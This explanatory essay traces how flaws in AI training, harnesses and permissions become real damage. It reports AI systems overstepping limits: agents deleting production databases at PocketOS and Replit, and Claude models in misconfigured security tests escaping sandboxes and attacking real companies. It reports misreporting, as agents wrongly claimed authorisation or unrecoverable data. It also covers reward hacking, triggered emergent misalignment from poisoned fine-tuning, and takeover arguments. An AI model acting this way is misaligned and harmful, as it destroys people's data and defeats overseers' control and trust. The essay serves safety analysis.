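Researchers usually measure the effect by repeatedly asking open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and having another model grade the answers. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), training on insecure code raised one model's score for deception by 23.1 percentage points and its score on a broader test of misalignment by 13.4 points. Other models are barely affected. The same paper cites a rate of 0% for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that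 in two older families of open models, only the versions specialised for coding were affected. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the rate depends on the data, the model and the details of training, and that two models with the same rate can misbehave in entirely different ways. These experiments show that a narrow flaw can spread, but not how likely it is to spread in general.

One explanation is that a general change is easier to learn than a specific one. *Follow the Gradient* summarises work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that different kinds of harmful fine-tuning push models towards a shared internal representation of misalignment. Behaving badly in general fitted the training examples better and was more stable than behaving badly only in the narrow area they covered.

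Adding good examples to training data that contains insecure code can hide the resulting misalignment without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% and 2.1% of the time, respectively. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. With the same instruction, models trained on 20% insecure code had rates of 22.3% and 31.2%. Models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good examples showed the same pattern.

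Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, contained poison and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

The hotel's date error also appears only with certain inputs, but a tester who knows that date formats vary can guess which ones to try, whereas few people would think to test a bookings agent by mentioning fish. Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, and their repairs did reduce misbehaviour overall. Their results still matter for real training, because any harmful examples that slip in are likely to be a small part of a mostly good collection.

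### Reward hacking

A training environment can only reward what it measures. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score by exploiting how its work is scored instead of doing the intended task. If a model's job is to fix a program and its score is the number of tests that pass, it may learn to rewrite the tests. If a task has no honest solution, cheating is the only successful behaviour that training can reinforce. Anthropic has found that environments with such tasks, and those that are easy to cheat, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

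In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested how far the damage could spread by training a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's real environments that they knew to be vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat. In later simulations, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. It also gave advice on making bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. The copy from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

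Anthropic later ran a simplified simulation in which the only way to finish the task was to attack Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. The model trained to cheat attacked the site in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. But the cheating model appeared well behaved in evaluations that had no clear grader and no harmful way to earn a high score. Qi and colleagues warn that ordinary alignment tests would hardly reveal the problem.

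They had deliberately concentrated the bad environments, so these results show what heavy reward hacking can do, not what a normal training run usually produces. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the model learned to cheat and sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments, but it didn't become more broadly misaligned. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), however, independently reproduced the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour in a simple environment that anyone can use. Whether a model that cheats will also misbehave elsewhere seems to depend heavily on how its developers train it.

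*Shallow Beliefs* also found that making the environments harder to cheat reduced the misalignment. So did inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model in its training prompts that cheating is acceptable, so that a model that cheats is not learning to defy anyone. Training the model on invented documents meant to give it a protective belief did not work, even though the model behaved in tests as if it held the belief. Dubiński and colleagues found that after inoculation prompting, the misbehaviour could still return when prompts resembled the inoculation statement, even if they had the opposite meaning.

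### The software around the model

The harness, tools, configuration and instructions are easier to repair because people wrote them and can read them. Finding a defect in them can still take a long time, since a system with a faulty setting may appear to work properly.

A public example comes from the software used to train a model, which resembles an agent's harness. Anthropic tries not to reward or punish a model for its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, because doing so could teach the model to hide its real reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed this reasoning to the scoring system in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had already affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic traced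 the leak to several misconfigurations and found other problems in code that had grown messy over time.

Redwood Research argues that someone reading 100 random samples would probably have noticed the error. If 8% of samples contain it, the chance that 100 independent samples all miss it is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. But a separate error in Opus 4.6's training affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, and 100 samples would miss an error that rare at least 99% of the time. Spot checks are therefore very good at finding common defects but nearly useless for rare ones. Anthropic could correct the code, but this didn't undo what the three models had already learned.

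An agent's own harness can have simpler faults, such as giving the agent no way to stop. In one of the misconfigured security tests, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried and failed eight times to abort its task, then broke into other organisations' systems.

A tool's code may do exactly what its developer intended and still be unsafe to install. Ma and colleagues' database servers worked, but most came with setup instructions that requested more authority than the code used. The model also relies on a tool's description to decide when to call it. If the hotel's cancellation tool cancels every booking under a surname and its description leaves this out, a model that makes no mistakes can still cancel the wrong stays.

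Defects in the configuration are often the quickest to repair. In the misconfigured security tests, somebody had left an internet connection open. When Anthropic searched its own recent evaluations, it found various other incorrect sandbox settings that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox. Closing a connection may take only a minute, but someone has to know that it is open. Anthropic therefore now asks its partners to verify the settings before every evaluation.

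The prompts in those tests were also defective. They told the models that they had no internet access and didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic now recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if somebody misconfigures the network and the old statement becomes false.

Models don't reliably distinguish their owner's instructions from other text they read, so better wording can't repair every fault in this layer. In a 1,054-case test cited by Syed and colleagues, planted instructions succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4, a 2023 model. Even if the hotel's owner wrote a flawless prompt, the agent might still obey a sentence in a guest's email. That defect lies in the model, so it needs either better training or a harness that limits what the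 agent can do after reading the email.

### Code written by AI

These outer layers are ordinary software, and AI now writes a lot of it. A common measure of software quality is defect density, the number of known defects per thousand lines of code. It is crude because a team that tests carefully can find more defects, and so report a higher density, than a team with worse code that hardly tests. Even a low density leaves many defects in a large program. A program of 6.5 million lines would contain 6,500 defects at an assumed density of one per thousand lines.

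*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company with roughly that much code. The paper reviews mixed evidence from earlier research. Some studies found that AI-generated code makes programs more complex or needs rewriting more often, while a controlled experiment found that developers could maintain code written with AI's help just as well as code written without it. Those studies mostly concern how hard code is to work with later, which is related to, but different from, how many defects it has.

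In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output with AI. He et al. followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and the share labelled as AI-written rose from almost none to about 90%. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

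When developers make more changes, the number of defects can grow even if the share of changes with defects doesn't. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times. The company's total volume more than tripled, so if the probability that a change contains a serious defect had stayed the same, the number of such defects would have more than tripled too. Pull requests that fixed bugs increased faster than the rest, to 2.6 times their earlier level per developer. These fixes may have dealt with old defects or with new ones in AI-written code, and He and colleagues couldn't tell which.

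A developer reverts a change after noticing a problem, tracing it to that change and deciding that undoing it is better than correcting it. The hotel's date error might never lead to a revert, because nobody would notice it for weeks and then someone would probably correct one line. A security hole that no one has exploited doesn't lead to a revert either. He and colleagues acknowledge that counting reverts misses defects and incidents, and that developers may have used AI for the safer changes.

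Human review also declined. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. It may catch many of the same defects, but He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate it. A flat revert rate is therefore good evidence that AI-written changes didn't often cause obvious breakdowns, but much weaker evidence about hidden defects.

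This shift extends beyond one company. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that accept some changes without review. In these projects, 69% of AI agents' changes to tests and 25% of their bug fixes were merged without review, compared with 8% to 14% of human-written changes, depending on the type. The differences between types suggest that developers save their attention for riskier changes. Review of agents' work has been improving. Humans may have to work harder to review AI-written code than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. The paper found no extra rounds at its authors' own company, but AI-written changes there took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

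New training environments at Anthropic also arrived faster than people could check them. Redwood Research expects the problem to grow as companies hand more of AI development to AI. It argues that current models mainly try to do well in ways that someone might check, so they may miss errors like the one that exposed the chain of thought.

### Whether defects make an AI less dangerous

One objection to the whole argument is that faulty software usually just fails to work. If a defect stops the hotel's agent from reading emails, the agent won't cancel anyone's stay. On this view, an AI with more defects should be less able to do damage.

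Some sceptics about AI catastrophe develop the objection by describing two small targets. People who expect catastrophe often argue that only a tiny fraction of possible AGIs would be willing to leave humans in charge, so developers will probably miss that target. The sceptics reply that developers don't choose an AGI at random. They keep correcting it, and an AI that shouted abuse at everybody would never get through development. The second target is the set of AIs capable of defeating all of humanity. Developers remove flaws that interfere with an AI's everyday work, but nobody would be removing flaws in its ability to conquer the planet. The sceptics therefore expect any early hostile AIs to fail and alert people to the danger, and they think developers will learn to build safe AIs before anyone builds one that could win.

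Critics answer that companies will train AIs in strategy, computer security and running large organisations because those skills are valuable, and that an AI would need much the same skills to take over. The bullseye argument is only about takeover, and its defenders accept that a flawed AI with no hostile aims could still harm people by accident.

The main problem with the objection, as it applies to accidents, is that it treats every defect as a lack of skill. A system can be good at carrying out actions but choose the wrong ones. Such an agent is also more likely to reach customers than one that doesn't work, because developers notice breakdowns more easily. Suppose an agent in development has 90 defects that stop it working and 10 that make it do the wrong thing smoothly. The developers find and fix 89 of the first kind but only five of the second. Six defects remain when the agent goes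 into service, and five of them make it do the wrong thing, even though most of the original defects stopped it working. In ordinary software, for example, buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it, have caused many serious security holes in programs that otherwise worked well enough for people to use.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses the coin-collecting agent as an example of a system that produces the right outputs for the wrong reasons. When researchers moved the coin, the agent could still run through the level without difficulty. The model trained on poisoned fish recipes also kept its abilities, at least on a test of truthfulness, where it matched the original GPT-4o. Models trained only on insecure code did worse on that test, so some training flaws seem to reduce a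 model's accuracy. The experiments can't show how often flaws do this, because researchers try to exclude incoherent answers and loss of ability when they measure emergent misalignment.

The two kinds of defect also have different effects on long tasks. If an agent has a 5% chance of failing at each step and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete a fifty-step plan only about 8% of the time. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading systems still had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer tasks, which supports the sceptics. But an agent with a mistaken goal makes that mistake only once, however long the task, and then pursues the wrong goal as skilfully as it would have pursued the right one.

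In the misconfigured security tests, Claude models worked for about 10 to 34 hours per run. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target and could be reached over the network. Anthropic found that the model almost never questioned this assumption. The model then downloaded the company's user data and deleted records.

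## How a defect becomes damage through a tool

Claude Opus 4.7's mistaken assumption did damage because the model could reach the company's records and nothing stopped it from deleting them. Serious accidents with agents tend to share five conditions: the agent makes a wrong decision, it has enough authority to carry the decision out, nothing checks the decision before the agent acts, the effect is impossible or impractical to undo, and everything happens too fast for a person to step in.

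Suppose the hotel's agent decides that next summer's bookings are leftover test entries and tries to delete them. If its account doesn't have permission to delete bookings, it gets an error message. If the manager has to approve deletions, the manager refuses. If the calendar keeps deleted bookings for a month, someone can restore them that afternoon. If the agent can delete only one booking an hour, someone may notice after the third. The hotel permanently loses all the bookings only if every one of these protections is missing. Permissions and approvals can prevent the damage, while backups and limits on deletion speed mostly reduce it.

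The protections' failure rates can be multiplied together only if the protections fail independently. If the permissions, the approval step and the backup each fail independently one time in ten, all three fail together once in 1,000 wrong decisions. But if a single password gets the agent past all three, and the agent finds it one time in ten, they fail together once in ten wrong decisions.

### PocketOS, April 2026

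PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live production database, which those businesses depended on.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, gives the fullest account. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers get them, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It found an API token, a digital key that lets a program send commands to another company's systems, in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send Railway one command, which deleted the production database in nine seconds.

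Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

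Reports differ on how bad the damage was. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But the 30 hours in Crane's post is the time between the deletion and his writing the post. By then PocketOS was running again on the old backup, so the complete outage was shorter, though Crane didn't give its exact length.

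The newer data was missing for about two days. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced its recovery on the Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said that restoring it took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Mahmoud Abdelwahab), explains that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site.

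Railway confirms the command, the token's excessive authority and the immediate deletion. The nine seconds, the nature of the task and the trouble at the rental counters come only from Crane's account. His account gets some support from ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, in which an interviewer describes Crane showing the token's file, his written rules for the agent and the session log on his screen. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so its description of the files is more useful than its conclusion that companies need such software.

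The "confession" in Crane's title is weaker evidence. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far, and that agents can tell users what they want to hear. A model will usually produce an explanation on request, whether or not it matches what led to the action.

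| Link | What happened at PocketOS | What would have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | The agent tried to solve a credential problem by deleting a volume | Stopping to ask Crane for the right credential |
| Authority | A token meant for web domains could delete production data | A token that could change only domains, or no token within the agent's reach |
| No check | Railway carried out the command without asking anyone | A confirmation that the agent couldn't give on its own, such as a code sent to Crane's phone |
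| No way to undo it | The deletion took effect at once and the backups seemed to go with it | A delay before permanent deletion, or a recent backup stored elsewhere |
| Speed | The database was gone in nine seconds | A delay long enough for Crane to cancel the command |

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had complete authority. Abdelwahab answers that customers could also create tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious. A limited token might still not have saved the database. The limits restrict where a token works, not which commands it allows, and a token for managing a live service's domains may well have needed to work in production.

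A delay would have been more dependable. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to change their minds, but the same command sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions by either route now wait 48 hours. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so with this delay the same wrong decision and token would probably have caused only a short interruption. But a delay works only if someone notices the mistake in time, and the hotel's date error, which is less obvious than a missing database, could spoil reservations for weeks.

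The protections at PocketOS were far from independent of one another. In IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), the security specialist George Gerchow is most alarmed that the agent's credentials authorised the deletion and that the same interface also held the backups. The token gave the agent the authority to delete the volume and let it avoid the website's 48-hour delay. The same command also put the backups out of Crane's reach.

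The agent's speed hardly mattered once it had sent that command, because nobody could have cancelled it. Speed matters more when damage builds up gradually. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at a steady pace, a user who stopped it after 20 seconds would have saved about four-fifths of them, but few people watch an agent that closely.

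### Replit, July 2025

Nine months before the PocketOS deletion, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway, along with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

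The freeze failed because it was only an instruction, and nothing outside the model enforced it. The agent was working on a version still in development, but it could reach the production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. An agent working in development then cannot reach the production database, even if it disobeys an instruction.

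PocketOS also had written rules. In its account of the incident, the agent quoted one that prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover deleting a storage volume. A written rule can fail because the model doesn't follow it or because its author didn't foresee a harmful action. If permissions allow only listed actions, nobody has to foresee every harmful one.

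An agent that has just made a serious mistake is also an unreliable source on whether it can be repaired. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back because it had destroyed every version of the database, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces. He tried a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, and it worked. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, stated that a rollback included database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could recover. The data at PocketOS also looked lost but wasn't.

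Palmer (2025), who worked for Replit, later announced that the company would keep deleted databases recoverable for seven days. Other users have been less fortunate than Lemkin and Crane. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, July 2026) reports that an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season, leaving the show unable to air.

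### Knight Capital, August 2012

A defect in conventional software can cause damage in the same way. On 1 August 2012, a fault in an automated trading system cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's router took customers' orders for shares, split them into smaller orders and sent those to the exchanges. It contained an old routine named Power Peg, which counted the shares traded so far and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, the company moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which now had no way to stop.

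In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. The company meant to remove Power Peg at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started the old routine. While processing 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of short positions, which lose money when prices rise.

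The router needed authority to trade, but a limit on how much it traded would have helped. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the stray trades collected, but hadn't connected it to anything that could halt trading. At the morning's average pace, Knight's unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. The router also had no control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Knight couldn't simply delete trades it had made with other firms, and it took the loss on its positions.

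People can be too slow to stop an accident even when it lasts 45 minutes, as Knight's did. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the event. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

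### Permissions or the agent

After the PocketOS deletion, many people argued that the AI was not the real problem. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that internet users mostly blamed Crane. The security advisory firm IANS blamed human design choices such as excessive access and fragile backups. SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) argued similarly that in PocketOS and three other incidents, each agent did what it was built to do while everything around it failed.

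If they are right, any script with the same token could have caused the same loss. Railway's systems handled the agent's command as they would have handled one from an ordinary program. People had accidents with the command too. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a post on Railway's help forum, a customer reported deleting the wrong volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, and losing production data. The customer did not mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the command deleted volumes immediately and permanently. Knight's losses also came from a program with no AI.

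Others reply that an ordinary script would never have used Crane's token. If a credential doesn't work, a script normally stops with an error message, unless its programmer has told it to search other files for a better one. PocketOS's agent treated the credential mismatch as an obstacle and looked for a way round it. Abdelwahab points out that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and that it had judged deletion a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Claude Opus 4.7 and the other models in the misconfigured security tests took this kind of behaviour much further.

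A script could use any credential on the machine but in practice uses the ones its author wrote into it, while an agent may use any it finds, including forgotten ones. Crane's token could therefore have stayed in its file for years without harm and become dangerous on the day he gave an agent access to the file, even though nobody had changed the token's permissions.

Abdelwahab also writes, less convincingly, that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and sometimes makes things worse. But Knight's staff also made things worse while trying to repair them. An agent could also sometimes do better than a script. If Railway had returned a warning that the volume contained production data, a model might have read it and stopped, whereas a script would have carried on unless its author had planned for the warning.

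Everyone in the PocketOS dispute had an interest in who or what was blamed. Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI", which draws attention away from the lack of a delay in Railway's own systems. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and had already contacted lawyers. ServiceNow blamed the architecture, which it sells a product to fix. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part.

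The command would have failed without the token, and the token would have stayed in its file if the agent had not been looking for a way round the problem. People who blame permissions are right about what to fix first, because an owner can delete a forgotten token in a minute, but nobody can guarantee that a model won't go looking for one. Their claim that a script would have been just as dangerous is weaker, because permissions determine how much damage a wrong decision can do, but an agent's persistence affects how often it makes one using permissions that somebody forgot about. If agents become better at getting round obstacles without becoming better at judging when to stop, the same careless permissions will lead to more accidents.

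### What a catastrophe would require

None of these accidents is known to have killed anyone. A different kind of tool is the simplest change that could make the chain deadly. If an agent sets the dose on a drug pump, a wrong decision can injure a patient immediately, and restoring a backup cannot reverse an overdose. All the protection must come before the action, from the agent's judgement, its permissions, a person's approval or a physical limit on the pump.

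An agent could also cause deaths without controlling any machine. Suppose PocketOS had stored a hospital's records of allergies and prescriptions instead of car reservations. The same command could have left doctors without that information for two days, and patients could have died even though Railway eventually recovered every record. The rental businesses managed with payment histories and emails, and a hospital with up-to-date paper charts might manage too.

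A wider catastrophe would require a tool with much greater reach. PocketOS's token covered one customer's account, and Lemkin's agent deleted one database. Knight's router, which handled about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume. Some investors got worse prices and others got better ones, but the largest known loss was Knight's own.

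The damage could be much greater if one agent had authority over something that millions of people depend on, such as a power grid. The same is true of Dietterich and Horvitz's examples, which are weapons and devices that make biologically active molecules. Somebody would have to connect an agent to such a system, but Crane's token suggests that they might do so by accident. Crane left the token where an agent could find it, without knowing that it gave authority over his production database.

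Alternatively, many agents could make the same wrong decision at about the same time, because so many of them run on the same few models. Suppose a faulty update changes how a million agents work, and one in a thousand of them deletes its company's database that day. A thousand companies would need help at once. Restoring PocketOS's database took 30 minutes, so a single team restoring a thousand such databases one after another would need 500 hours, or about three weeks without a break. Damage that is easy to repair at one company could then last long enough at others to cause serious harm.

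Some sceptics about AI catastrophe expect that small accidents might prompt people to fix such weaknesses before a large one happens. Railway added its delay within days of the PocketOS deletion, although a customer's loss on 13 April had already exposed the same gap. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight dealt with that exact problem but didn't consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems. Ten months later, Knight lost about sixty times as much through its router.

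## What share of runs and systems acts dangerously

The accidents at PocketOS and Knight Capital show how a system can do damage, but not how often systems do it. Nobody publishes a count of the agents that found a stray credential and left it alone, and calculating a rate requires searching the uneventful runs too. In the summer of 2026, two organisations searched runs from their own security tests for cases where an agent had acted against real people or companies. The rate works out at about 0.004% of runs from the figures in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and about 8% from those in the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*.

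### Models, deployments, runs and actions

A claim that some share of AI systems is dangerous can refer to models, deployments, runs or actions. A deployment is one installation of an agent, such as the one at a particular hotel. A run is one attempt at a task, which may take thousands of actions.

Suppose 10,000 hotels use agents built on ten models, with 1,000 hotels on each. One of the models has a flaw that makes it cancel the wrong stay in one run out of 20,000. Each hotel's agent does 1,000 runs a year, and each run takes 20 actions. That single flaw produces all of these shares:

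| What someone counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Models with the flaw | 1 in 10 |
| Deployments with the flaw | 1 in 10 |
| Deployments that cancel a wrong stay within a year | about 1 in 200 |
| Runs with a wrong cancellation | 1 in 200,000 |
| Actions that are wrong cancellations | 1 in 4 million |

Somebody could call the flaw widespread or vanishingly rare without misstating a number.

Sharing models also makes failures cluster. Suppose each of the ten models has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. On average, 100 of the 10,000 hotels will have a flawed agent, but there is about a 90% chance that none will and about a 10% chance that at least 1,000 will. If every hotel instead had its own separately trained model with the same 1% chance of a flaw, the average would still be 100, but the number of flawed agents would almost always fall between 70 and 130.

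A good record across many deployments is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If 1,000 hotels run one model without trouble, they have tested that model many times but revealed little about the other nine. Copies of a flawed model needn't all fail on the same day. A flaw triggered by an ambiguous date will surface at different hotels in different weeks, while one triggered by the change of year could affect all of them on the same night.

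### Six runs in 141,006

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached another company's live systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own security tests for similar incidents. The tests it searched were the misconfigured ones in which Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, a standard way to measure hacking ability. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, so it ran them without the misuse safeguards it adds to its public products. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the test environments. The prompts described these environments as simulations, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left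 them connected to the internet.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations. The first two organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the access.

Six runs in 141,006 is a rate of 4.3 per 100,000. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the count) would be 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000. But four of the six were Opus 4.7's attempts at the exercise whose fictional target shared its name with a real company. If Irregular had picked a different name, the count might have been two. Counting those four runs as one event gives three events, a rate of 2.1 per 100,000 and an interval of 0.4 to 6.2.

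The three events may not be independent, because they shared a supplier. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the public disclosures about its environments to one issue in a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. Systems that run on different models can thus fail together because they share an environment.

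That article's title uses a later, larger count. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of many tests unrelated to security. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and found no further incidents as serious as these four.

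Seven in 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million, roughly 3,000 times lower than the July rate. The rate fell because Anthropic had added a vast number of transcripts in which the model usually had no instruction to attack anything and no way to reach a real target, not because the models had become safer. The larger search is useful for finding missed cases, but the rate calculated from it is nearly meaningless.

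The number of known incidents also depends on whether anyone looks for them. Rep. Casar's office, in the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven. Anthropic produced all these counts itself, but it has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation. METR's earlier review of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also veto its publication, although the company made no redactions.

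### When the targets looked real

The three models in the July review behaved differently once they saw signs that their targets were real. To find out why, Anthropic restarted each model from chosen points in its transcript, sometimes after editing what the model had just seen, and watched what it did next.

Claude Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on. In replays of one run, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company had existed for years made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and nearly all of that was reading rather than changing or probing anything. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7's behaviour seems to have depended on whether it thought it had permission. When Anthropic asked the model whether it had authorisation, it said yes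 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given it, the model always acknowledged that nobody had.

Claude Mythos 5 took longer to deter. Early in its run, it wrote that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems displayed a date in 2026, and released harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. In replays of the run, stronger hints led it to mention possible real harm more often, but it did not act less often. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine stopped the original plan every time.

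Reminders quickly became less effective. When Anthropic restated which systems were part of the exercise, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the most recent text in its context, but in only 40% if three turns of its own work followed the reminder. The harness could repeat the reminder before every action, but stopping would still depend on the model.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, behaved best. It decided that it was dealing with a replica of the whole internet and broke into an outside organisation's system, but it stopped when it recognised a real company's name. In July, Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that more advanced models might respond better. The replays made that reading much weaker, because the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time when restarted from the point where it had originally stopped.

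This was only one run, and its outcome may have been lucky. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would have about a 90% chance of stopping within 400 actions. But if whatever made it continue in one stretch also made it continue in the next, it might never stop. Anthropic could not tell which case was closer to the truth. When instructions allowed the same model to end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time, within four turns of losing its original target.

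### Ten runs in 122

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the UK government. In July 2026, it was comparing two practice networks by having seven models try to solve a security challenge on them. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had arranged for the developers' misuse filters to be off. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and shut down all the runs within an hour.

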